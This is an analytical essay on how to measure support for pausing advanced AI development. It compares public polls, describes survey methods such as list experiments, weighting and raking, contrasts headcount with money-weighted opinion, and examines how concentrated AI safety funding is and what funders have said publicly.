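| YouGov | 3 April 2023, 20,810 adults | A six-month pause on some AI development, after a description of the letter | 69% for, 13% against |
| Elsey and Moss | April 2023, 2,444 adults | A similar pause, with views from both sides | 51% for, 25% against |
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks", until regulations are stronger | 67% for, 16% against |
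| Bryson Gillette | 29 September to 5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds for |
| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% for the ban, 17% for no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban, 66% for standards |
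| Common Dreams, on Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |

The AI Policy Institute's pair of questions suggests that opinion isn't settled, even though most of these polls put support at around two-thirds. Support for a temporary ban was 63% when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The institute reads the higher figure as a refusal to leave AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition. In its questions about local data centres, support for a ban likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules, though the wording of the ban stayed the same.

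A pause campaigner could fairly object that the institute described the standards as requiring companies to include guardrails that stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. Many campaigners want a pause because they think nobody yet knows how to build such guardrails. A respondent who took the description at face value was therefore choosing between a ban and a world where the problem had been solved without one.

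In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That is close to a conditional ban, and it got almost four times the support that the ban got when it was set against standards. The two proposals differ, since an AI system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than a human. But the survey also presented the statement without a rival policy or any drawbacks, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions its drawbacks.

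Bryson Gillette's respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support as many as they liked. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, which means at least a third of all adults supported both that and an immediate pause. They may have wanted a pause now and slow development afterwards, or they may have liked anything that sounded cautious. The answers from people who work in AI were harder to interpret. Heavily regulated development was their most popular option, yet about 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few supported both.

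The Data for Progress question has a different fault, because it combines policies that people might want to separate. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Someone who wanted the pause but thought a permanent ban foolish could only support or oppose the whole package. The 68% therefore doesn't measure support for the pause or the ban separately.

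Other polls ask about the speed of AI development but not about policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults, from a panel recruited at random, think AI is developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% think it is developing too slowly. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February. The headline finding of *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) is that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That question mentions a drawback of going slowly, but like any question about speed alone, it can't separate supporters of regulation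 from supporters of a pause.

### Support and priority

People can favour a policy without caring much about it. In the poll where 51% supported a pause, 72% of adults said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) describes a later survey in which 58% supported a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet 68% worried at most a little about AI in daily life. Of those who disagreed with the statement, 36% said they did so because other problems mattered more.

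Worry has risen since then, but when Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults in early 2025, 56% still worried only a little or not at all. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), 84% of voters surveyed in July 2026 named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration or healthcare as their most important issue, leaving 16% for AI and all other issues. A politician can safely ignore a policy that two-thirds of voters favour if almost none of them will base their vote on it.

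Even among members of the AI safety movement, who all care about AI, the difference between supporting a policy and giving it priority matters because funders set budgets. A foundation's staff might favour a pause but give pause campaigns nothing, because they expect technical research to reduce the danger more per dollar. Members might also favour a pause but want half the movement's money spent on winning one. Asking both groups whether they support a pause would miss this large disagreement, while asking how they would divide the money would reveal it.

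### Why a probability is not a policy preference

Surveys of AI experts often ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that this treats researchers as forecasters with special access to the future and hides how much they disagree about what the problem is. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and instead asked what one thing worried them most. About 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use, misuse or misinformation.

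That figure has limits too. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey separately counted worries about alignment and control, which made up another 4%. Only 7.6% of the people invited took part. But the objection to relying on probabilities is sound.

Whether to support a pause depends on how much it would reduce the danger and on its downsides. Suppose one member puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and thinks a pause would cut it to 39%, because other countries would carry on. Another puts it at 5% and thinks a pause would cut it to 2%. The second member has three times as much to gain from a pause as the first. Anyone relying on a survey that asked only for the probability of catastrophe would probably mistake the first member for the stronger supporter of a pause.

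In the 2023 data, expecting extinction from AI was only loosely connected to supporting a pause. Elsey and Moss found that people who expected extinction were more likely to support a pause. But only 22% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 51% supported a pause. So at least 29% of adults, more than half of those who supported a pause, thought extinction less likely than that. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would ever surpass human intelligence, but more in favour of pausing it.

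Estimates of risk are still worth collecting, because they help to explain a disagreement once a survey has found one.

### Why people might hide what they think

A policy analyst may privately favour a pause even though the foundation that pays her salary opposes one. She has reason to keep quiet at conferences, and some reason to tick "unsure" on a survey if she suspects someone at the foundation could identify her. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misstate what they want because honesty would hurt them socially or professionally.

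The pressure can also lead people to hide doubts about a pause, so the movement's hidden opinions may not all favour one. A PauseAI volunteer who now thinks a pause is unworkable may not want to tell the friends she lobbied with. Someone who works at an AI company may exaggerate his support for a pause among people who disapprove of his job.

Kuran was mainly interested in what happens when many people hide the same view. Suppose ten employees all favour a pause, but each will say so only after enough colleagues have. One needs nobody to go first, two need two colleagues, and the other seven need three, four and so on up to nine. The first employee speaks, nobody follows, and the office seems to contain a single dissenter. But if one of the two who needed two colleagues becomes slightly bolder and needs only one, she speaks second, the other speaks third, and the rest follow one by one until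 all ten have spoken. Public support for a pause has gone from 10% to 100% without anyone changing their mind about it. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. It is also a reason not to treat a lack of public dissent, or a sudden wave of it, as a measure of what staff believe.

The simplest remedy is for an outside organisation to collect the answers anonymously. It should take no money from the funders, since respondents will not trust a promise of secrecy from another grantee. It should keep the raw answers to itself and publish only group totals. Even without names, "governance researcher, Washington, six years' experience, organisation of fewer than ten people" could easily describe only one person in a field this small, so the survey should use broad categories and report nothing for groups of fewer than, say, ten.

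Anonymity makes reminders harder because the researcher doesn't know who has replied. A separate form mostly solves this. After finishing the survey, people enter their email address on another page that isn't linked to their answers, and the researcher reminds only those who haven't entered theirs.

Another approach is to ask people what others think. Someone afraid to admit to a view may still report honestly how common it is. Elsey and Moss tried this with the risk of extinction from AI. About 9% of adults said AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, but on average respondents guessed that 18% of the population thought so. Some people may have been hiding their own belief, or respondents may have overestimated how many others held it. Elsey and Moss say their data can't distinguish the two. The same problem would arise in AI safety, where a few people who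 post constantly could make their view seem common.

### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without anyone, including the researcher, learning that they hold it. The researcher splits respondents at random into two halves. One half sees four ordinary statements and reports how many are true of them, but not which ones:

- I have worked for a government.
- I have published a research paper in the past two years.
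- I have lived in more than two countries.
- I have changed jobs since 2023.

The other half sees the same four statements plus a fifth: "I would support an immediate pause even if my organisation's main funder opposed one." Someone who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether they agree with the fifth statement, because they could be counting any three of the five.

Since chance decided who saw which list, the ordinary statements should be true equally often in both halves. Any difference between the averages must come from the added statement. If the average is 2.1 with four statements and 2.5 with five, then:

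share who agree with the added statement = 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4, or **40%**

Respondents lose this protection if they answer "five," which reveals that they hold the sensitive view, or "zero," which reveals that they don't. Researchers therefore choose ordinary statements that are rarely all true or all false of the same person. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four.

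The price of this secrecy is a great deal of precision, because the estimate includes all the random variation in the ordinary statements. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 500 in each half, and the count of ordinary statements has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the control group's average is 1/500. For the other group it is (1 + 0.4 × 0.6)/500, or 1.24/500, assuming that the sensitive view is unrelated to the ordinary ones. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

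2.24/500 = 0.00448

If a list experiment with 1,000 respondents puts the share at 40% with a variance of about 0.0045, the standard error is 0.067 and the margin of error is about 13 points. The true share could be from 27% to 53%. Asking all 1,000 people directly would give a variance of 0.24/1,000 and a margin of 3 points. The list experiment therefore needs nearly 19 times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question, which could be more people than the movement has. With 400 respondents, its margin would be 21 points.

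A better design uses two lists of different ordinary statements. Everyone answers both lists, but half the respondents see the sensitive statement in one list and the rest see it in the other. Averaging the two estimates roughly halves the variance, so the margin of error for 1,000 people falls from 13 points to about 9.

The choice between a direct question and a list experiment depends on how much hiding the researcher expects, because a direct question can give a precise but badly wrong estimate if people are afraid. If 30% of staff say openly that they would defy the funder and a simple list experiment with 1,000 people gives 40%, the difference could be due to fear or chance. If only 10% say so openly and the list experiment still gives 40%, chance is a poor explanation. In a community of a few thousand people, researchers should first make data collection anonymous. A list experiment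 is worth adding for the one question people have most reason to fear, if several hundred of them will answer it.

### A questionnaire for members and funders

Researchers can compare members' answers with funders' only if both groups get identically worded questions. The form below defines a pause as "a halt, enforced by governments, to the training of AI systems more powerful than today's best".

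1. **Policy.** Which of these would you most like the US government to adopt in the next twelve months? (a) An immediate pause. (b) A law that starts a pause if a specified accident or test result occurs. (c) Mandatory safety tests and the power to block unsafe models, with no general pause. (d) Voluntary commitments by companies. (e) Nothing that slows AI development. (f) I have no settled view.
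2. **Other countries.** If China refused to join a pause, should the United States pause anyway, pause only for as long as it would keep its lead, or not pause?
3. **Ending.** What should end a pause? (a) A date fixed in advance. (b) A finding by outside evaluators that developers have met stated safety conditions. (c) A new vote of Congress. (d) Nothing; the halt should be permanent.
4. **Trade-off.** Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe from AI is 10% with mandatory testing and 5% with a five-year pause, and the pause also delays new medical treatments by five years. Which would you choose?
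5. **Money.** How would you divide $100 between campaigning for a pause, working for other binding regulation, technical safety research, and anything else?
6. **Strength.** How likely are you to change your answer to question 1 in the next year, from 0 to 10? Would you stop working for, or giving to, an organisation that campaigned against that answer?
7. **Other people.** Out of 100 members of the movement, how many would choose an immediate pause in question 1? Out of 100 people who direct funders' money?
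8. **Candour.** In the past year, have you kept quiet about your answer to question 1 because of how a funder, employer or colleague might react?

Question 4 deliberately offers no neutral answer. It also fixes the facts, so people who disagree about whether a pause would work have to consider the same case. Researchers can learn more by varying the numbers at random, so some respondents read that a pause would cut the risk only from 10% to 9%. If funders and members give similar answers to each version but different answers to question 1, they probably disagree about what a pause would achieve. If members choose the pause even for a reduction of one percentage point and funders refuse it even for five, they disagree about how much safety is worth.

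The order of the policies in question 1 should vary too, since people favour options near the top of a list. Before the survey goes out, a few pause campaigners and a few foundation staff should read the draft and explain in their own words what each question means. If the campaigners think "mandatory safety tests" means a formality and the foundation staff think it means a regulator that can shut a company down, the question needs rewriting.

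## Weighting the answers by people or by money

Researchers who survey a movement have to decide how much each answer counts. A plain average doesn't represent all members equally, because some kinds of member answer surveys far more readily than others. Weighting answers by how much money each person controls can turn a clear majority for a pause into a small minority, even though nobody's answer has changed.

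### Correcting for who answered

Post-stratification means reweighting survey answers so that groups have the shares they have in the population. The researcher sorts respondents into groups, finds each group's true share of the community from some outside source, and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the community / group's share of the sample

If students make up 10% of the community but 20% of the sample, each student counts as half a person.

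The 2024 EA Survey shows how much the choice of weighting can matter. About 1,850 people answered its questions on causes, including one on what percentage of EA's resources should go to "longtermist" causes, which include preventing global catastrophes, and what percentage to near-term causes that help humans, such as global health. Respondents also rated their own engagement with EA from 1 to 5, and the analysts counted a 4 or 5 as highly engaged.

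| Respondents | Longtermist causes | Near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Less engaged | 29.7% | 45.8% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 35.0% | 36.6% |
| Everyone, if 20% of the community is highly engaged | 31.5% | 42.6% |

The unweighted averages in Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* are nearly tied. They also imply that about 57% of respondents were highly engaged, since that is the share needed for the two groups' longtermist figures to average 35.0%. The near-term figures imply the same share.

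Few people would expect 57% of a movement to be highly engaged. If the true share is 20%, the longtermist average falls to about 31.5% (0.2 × 38.9 + 0.8 × 29.7) and the near-term average rises to about 42.6% (0.2 × 29.6 + 0.8 × 45.8). The gap between them grows from less than 2 points to about 11.

The 20% is an assumption, though, and nobody knows the real figure. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* tries to estimate it by comparing that year's respondents with other records. For example, 613 respondents said they belonged to the EA Forum, which had 1,522 active accounts, and 907 said they belonged to local groups, whose organisers reported 2,124 regular attendees. These comparisons suggested that about 40% of highly engaged people had taken the survey. Since 926 of them had responded, there were probably about 2,315 in all.

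The less engaged were harder to count. There were about 2,400 moderately engaged people if 30% of them had responded to the survey, but about 7,300 if only 10% had. Rethink Priorities estimated that there were about 6,500 active effective altruists in total, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000. That would make 36% of them highly engaged, with a range of 23% to 49%.

If 36% of the community is highly engaged, near-term human causes lead longtermist causes by 40% to 33%. Across the whole range of estimates for that share, they lead by about 4 to 10 points. The 2019 estimate also leaves out people who have only read a few articles, whom the 2024 survey counted among the less engaged, so a highly engaged share of 20% is reasonable if membership is defined loosely. Longtermist causes would lead only if more than 63% of the community were highly engaged. It is therefore fairly safe to say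 that the correction favors near-term human causes, though its size is uncertain.

I don't read much into the original tie anyway. The survey's averages for its four categories of cause add up to about 106%, perhaps because they don't all cover the same respondents. A discrepancy that large could easily hide a lead of a point or two.

These figures measure cause priorities, not views on AI policy. Someone who wants every dollar spent on longtermist causes might want it spent on pandemics or technical AI research, and might strongly oppose a pause. Engagement strongly predicted which causes people favoured, but it may not predict support for a pause. If more and less engaged people support a pause equally, weighting by engagement won't change the result.

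### Where weighting fails

Post-stratification works if the people who answered in each group think like the people in that group who didn't. Suppose half of the highly engaged members and half of the less engaged members favour a pause, but in both groups supporters are twice as likely as opponents to respond. The survey will find 67% support in each group. Reweighting the groups to match the community's actual mix of engagement levels will leave the overall estimate at 67%, which is 17 points too high.

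Weighting can even make an estimate worse. Suppose true support is 40% among both highly engaged and less engaged members. The highly engaged hear about the survey from several places, and 40% of those who respond are supporters. The less engaged mostly hear about it from a pause campaign's newsletter, so 70% of those who respond are supporters. If the highly engaged make up 57% of the sample, the unweighted estimate is 53%. Weighting them down to 20% raises the estimate to 64%, because it gives more weight to the group whose responses are biased.

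A weighting variable is most useful when it predicts both whether people respond and what they think. For a survey about a pause, good candidates would be membership of a campaign group, employment at an AI company and dependence on a large funder for one's salary. A campaign group knows roughly how many members it has, and a staff census can supply the other two figures. Age and sex are easier to collect but would probably correct much less of the bias. Taking each group's share of the community from another open-link survey would be a mistake, since the same people may have been too busy to answer that one.

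Researchers often know the community's totals for several characteristics but not how they combine. They might know that 20% of members are highly engaged and 40% live in the United States, but not how many highly engaged members live in the United States. Raking deals with this by correcting for one characteristic at a time, over and over.

Suppose 1,000 people respond:

| | United States | Elsewhere | Total |
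|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 350 | 250 | 600 |
| Less engaged | 150 | 250 | 400 |

The researcher first multiplies the highly engaged row by one third and the less engaged row by two, which makes the weighted sample 20% highly engaged. But Americans now make up 41.7% of the sample. Scaling them down to 40%, and everyone else up to 60%, lowers the highly engaged share to 19.8%. Correcting engagement again leaves the American share at 40.05%, and another round or two makes the remaining error too small to matter.

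Raking never changes how strongly the characteristics are associated. In the raw table, 350 of the highly engaged respondents are American and 250 are not, while 150 of the less engaged are American and 250 are not. The odds ratio is 2.33, and it stays 2.33 after any number of rounds because each step multiplies a whole row or column by the same factor. If the true ratio is 1 and the raw table's is higher because highly engaged Americans were especially keen to respond, the raked sample will match both sets of totals but still contain too many of them.

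### What weighting does to precision

Weighting also makes an estimate noisier, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the cost. If respondents' answers are independent and each has variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)², where w is each person's weight and Σ means the sum over everyone. Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance of a simple average of m people, gives the effective sample size:

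**m = (Σw)² / Σw²**

Four people with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 3 have an effective sample size of 6²/12, which is 3.

In the EA Survey example, each highly engaged respondent gets a weight of 0.20/0.57, or 0.35, and each less engaged respondent gets 0.80/0.43, or 1.86. The 1,850 weighted answers are then about as precise as 1,190 equally weighted ones, which is a reasonable loss of precision for removing a bias of several points.

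Weighting loses much more precision when a large part of the community has hardly responded. Suppose volunteers are 10% of the community but only five of the 1,850 respondents. Each volunteer then gets a weight of 37, and the effective sample size falls to about 410. If no volunteers respond, weighting can't help. Researchers often cap the largest weights, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier. With only five volunteers, though, it is more sensible to survey more of them.

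Kish's effective sample size accounts only for the noise that unequal weights add. It leaves out the damage from biased response, which the effective sample size from Meng's identity measures. A Kish effective size of 1,190 therefore doesn't make the EA Survey as good as a random sample of 1,190 people.

### Counting money instead of people

Headcount opinion is the average view when each person counts once. Money-weighted opinion is the average view when each person counts in proportion to the money they control. Let G again be 1 for a person who favours a pause and 0 for one who doesn't, and let M be the money that person controls. Headcount opinion is the average of G, and money-weighted opinion is the average of M × G divided by the average of M. The difference between them is:

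money-weighted − headcount = (average of MG) / (average of M) − (average of G)

= [(average of MG) − (average of M) × (average of G)] / (average of M)

This is the algebra of Meng's identity, with control of money in place of responding to the survey, so the expression in square brackets is again a covariance: the correlation between money and opinion, ρ, times both standard deviations. Dividing the standard deviation of money by its average gives the coefficient of variation (CV), a measure of how unequally people share the money. So:

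**money-weighted − headcount = ρ × CV × σ**

where σ is the standard deviation of opinion. The two kinds of opinion are the same if everyone controls the same amount, if money and opinion are uncorrelated, or if everyone agrees.

Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. An ordinary consumer price index weights each household in proportion to its spending, so a family that spends three times as much counts three times as much. Ley (2005), in *Whose Inflation?*, calls such an index "plutocratic" and compares it with a "democratic" index that counts households equally. The paper's formula for the difference between the two indexes' spending shares is the formula above, with a household's spending in place of M.

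Ley's figures for Spain show that the gap between plutocratic and democratic inflation can change direction while inequality stays the same. In 1993, plutocratic inflation was about 0.11 percentage points higher. In 1994 it was 0.08 points lower, and by 1997 it was 0.13 points higher again. Ley used the same survey of household spending throughout, so only prices changed. In some years prices rose faster for what richer households bought, and in others for what poorer households bought.

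Unequal wealth in a movement increases the effect of any disagreement between donors and members, but it doesn't determine which group is more radical. Large donors could be less supportive than members of an immediate pause but more supportive of mandatory testing, so the calculation has to be done separately for each policy.

### A community of 1,000 people

In a hypothetical community of 1,000 people, one donor controls 70% of the money and opposes a pause. Nine other large donors share 25% equally, and three of them favour a pause. The remaining 990 people share 5%, and 60% of them favour a pause, with no difference between richer and poorer members of this group.

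| Group | People | Share of money | Number in favour | Adds to headcount support | Adds to money-weighted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | 1 | 70% | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| Other large donors | 9 | 25% | 3 | 0.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Everyone else | 990 | 5% | 594 | 59.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 597 | **59.7%** | **11.3%** |

If the largest donor switched to supporting a pause, support would rise from 59.7% to 59.8% by headcount and from 11.3% to 81.3% when weighted by money. If all 396 opponents among the 990 switched instead, money-weighted support would rise by only 2 points.

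The correlation between money and opinion in this community is tiny. If the 990 all have equal amounts, the CV of money is about 22.3 and σ is 0.49, so a gap of −48.4 points implies a correlation of −0.044. When the largest donor switches, the correlation becomes +0.020, with a gap of 22 points in the opposite direction. A researcher testing whether richer members were less likely to support a pause would probably call either correlation negligible, even though the gaps are large. In the Spanish data, where the CV of household spending was about 0.7, a correlation of −0.044 and the same σ would produce a gap of only 1.5 points.

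When the largest donor is excluded, headcount support among the other 999 people is still about 60%, while money-weighted support is 38%. The nine donors and everyone else do disagree, but including the largest donor more than doubles the gap between the two measures. Anyone who publishes a money-weighted figure should also publish one that excludes the largest donor.

To measure money-weighted opinion, a researcher needs the view of every large donor and can sample the rest. A random sample of 100 people from this whole community would miss the largest donor nine times out of ten, and the researcher would then be estimating something close to the 38%.

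### How concentrated the money is

Kish's formula also works as a measure of concentration. If the weights are amounts of money, and s is each person's share of the total, (Σw)²/Σw² becomes:

**effective number of funders = 1 / Σs²**

Four funders of equal size have an effective number of 4. If one gives 97% of the money and the others give 1% each, the number is about 1.06. In the community of 1,000, the effective number is 2.0, so money-weighted opinion there is about as volatile as the average of two people's views.

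Manifund, a platform that channels donations to AI safety projects, lists the field's main funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), along with their 2025 giving and expected 2026 giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice.

| Funder | Description | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
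| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to rich donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's fund, which Moskovitz joined in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant process for several donors | 0 | 45 |
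| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent grants | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | | 17 | 53 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share is 409/566, or 72%, for 2025 and 54% for 2026, while the effective number of funders rises from 1.8 to 3.0. Its share falls because other funders are expected to grow even faster than it does. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

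Some of the numbers used to measure how far the money has spread out are uncertain, including the $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list of them. That programme also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people, so some of the money may go to work that few people would call AI safety. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is 62% and the effective number of funders is 2.4.

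Longview's figure is uncertain too. The $200 million comes from a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* instead estimated about $350 million by doubling Longview's giving for the first half of the year. That would lower Coefficient Giving's share to almost exactly half.

The double counting matters most where one donor gives through several organisations. Manifund reports that Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and Tallinn $34 million. At the launch of Lightcone Commons, Moskovitz was also listed as giving about $5 million to its first round and Tallinn about $10 million. If these sums are credited to the donors, and all of Coefficient Giving's money to Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple accounts for 56% of the total and the effective number is 2.9.

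But according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed across all causes in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. If a fifth of its AI money in 2026 also comes from other donors, the couple's share is about 45% and the effective number is about 4.

| Calculation | Largest share | Effective number |
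|---|---|---|
| 2025, Manifund's figures | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2025, with Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million | 69% | 2.0 |
| 2026, Manifund's figures | 54% | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |
| 2026, with Longview at $350 million | 50% | 3.3 |
| 2026, by donor, with all of Coefficient Giving's money credited to Moskovitz and Tuna | 56% | 2.9 |
| 2026, by donor, with a fifth of it credited to one other donor | 45% | 4.0 |

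Every version for 2026 has a higher effective number than either version for 2025, and in every version one funder or couple gives between 45% and 62% of the money. If everyone else disagreed with them, they would have the money-weighted majority only if their share were above half, and the data aren't good enough to show whether it is.

The table leaves out hundreds of smaller funders, but including them would make little difference to the effective number. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces Manifund's database of grants, counts more than 700 funders of AI safety. If 700 missing funders gave a total of $100 million in 2026, the effective number would rise only from 3.0 to 3.4.

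In a community of 10,000 people with an effective number of 3, the CV of money is about 58. If opinion is evenly split, a correlation of just 0.01 between money and support for a pause would make support 29 points higher when weighted by money than when counted by head.

### Whose money is it?

So far the calculation has counted a foundation as one person with one opinion, even though donors supply the money and staff choose the grants. Coefficient Giving has recently given individual grantmakers more say in decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it.

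According to Manifund, 43 of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking staff work on AI-focused teams. If each were counted as controlling an equal share of the $1 billion, the effective number of funders for 2026 would rise from 3 to about 22. I don't think that figure should replace the lower one, since the donors could presumably stop supplying the money if they disliked the grants. But it fairly describes who usually makes the decisions. A researcher should calculate money-weighted opinion once with the donors' views and once with the staff's, and treat any difference between the two as a finding.

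The distinction may soon matter more. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Much of it would belong to employees, so the number of large donors could rise sharply. Smith also describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives. If many of the new donors give through it, one organisation will still decide where the money goes, even though it comes from more people. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that they have "basically no idea" how much will arrive.

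### Which average to use

Ley opens by quoting the economist Francis Edgeworth: "There are as many kinds of averages as there are purposes." A journalist who wants to know whether the AI safety movement supports a pause needs headcount opinion, weighted to match the community. So do a campaign group that claims to speak for the members and a funder that wonders whether members will go along with its strategy. Money-weighted opinion is irrelevant to those questions, however lopsided the funding is.

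An organisation deciding whether to apply for a grant to campaign for a pause needs to know what funders want. For that decision, one sympathetic billionaire matters more than 594 sympathetic members. Even when answers are weighted by money, the questionnaire's item on dividing $100 is a better guide than its item on policy.

For estimating what work the movement could get done, it makes more sense to weight answers by hours worked than by headcount or money. If 20% of effective altruists are highly engaged and give ten hours a week each, while the rest give one, the highly engaged supply 71% of the hours. Weighting the 2024 EA Survey's answers by these hours gives longtermist causes 36.3% and near-term human causes 34.2%, reversing their order by headcount.

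## Finding out what funders and leaders want

So few people direct the AI safety movement's money that a researcher could list nearly all of them. Few of them are likely to answer a questionnaire, so the evidence has to come from their public statements, their grants and surveys of invited leaders, each of which can mislead.

### What they say in public

Holden Karnofsky was still at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, when he wrote *We're Not Ready* (2023). "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he said, but he doubted that the partial pauses governments might actually adopt would help. A temporary ban might stop large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms and build more hardware. When the ban ended, AI might advance much faster than if nobody had paused, with a fiercer international race.

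A pause campaigner could quote the first half of that and count Karnofsky as a supporter, and an opponent could quote the second half. His *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* says that in practice he was promoting a system in which developers watch for early signs of dangerous abilities and commit in advance to having protections ready, or else to pausing until they are. That is closest to a pause triggered by an event. So a researcher should record the exact proposal a leader endorsed, and whether it was as an ideal or as something to lobby for this year.

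Signatures on open letters have the same problem. When the EA Forum hosted a debate about pausing in 2023, the organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter calling for one. Those participants had signed the letter as a compromise, to show support for some other position.

Leaders also sometimes speak only for themselves. Karnofsky said that the views in his post were his own and not the foundation's, and he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. His post is good evidence about his own views in 2023, but weak evidence about his colleagues' views, and weaker still about those of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money he and his colleagues were directing.

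Luke Muehlhauser, of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that its AI staff spend almost no time advocating specific policies. They fund other people to do that, who sometimes push for nearly opposite policies. Speaking for himself, he called for substantial regulation of the leading AI companies, whose safety precautions he considered inadequate. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

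The foundation's own publications say much less about a pause. Coefficient Giving says in its 2025 letter that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and is backing a range of approaches. When it announced a rapid expansion of its AI work, it described grants for alignment research, forecasting and new organisations, as well as a new head of AI policy in Washington, but did not mention a pause or public campaigning. In its November 2025 newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) promoted its case for funding both work that harnesses AI's benefits and work that reduces its risks. Someone who believes in both could still want a temporary pause, though probably not a permanent ban.

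In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna herself said the AI funding has three aims: to show what advanced systems can do, to develop technical and policy safeguards, and to train people for the field. She also said she came to feel the urgency of AI risk partly by trusting the colleagues closest to the work, and that the people who understand a problem best should set the direction. If she applies that to legislation, the answer she gives a researcher who asks for her view on a pause might largely reflect the staff's view.

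The positions of two other funders are much clearer. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute said that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't quickly agree to stop. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Both were public campaigns, so the institute's support for campaigning is also clear.

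Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded that institute, signed the 2023 letter. His published funding priorities include speed limits on AI training and a global off-switch for data centres. The priorities of his Survival and Flourishing Fund are harder to infer, because a panel of recommenders assesses applicants and the grants mix the panel's judgements with the donors'. Both the fund and the institute have given money to PauseAI US. So at least two of the movement's funders are willing to pay for pause campaigning, and any claim that "the funders" oppose a pause has to be about Coefficient Giving and its donors.

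### Asking the leaders

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small event for leaders in the field called the Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026, the event's organisers surveyed people who were due to attend. They published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100.

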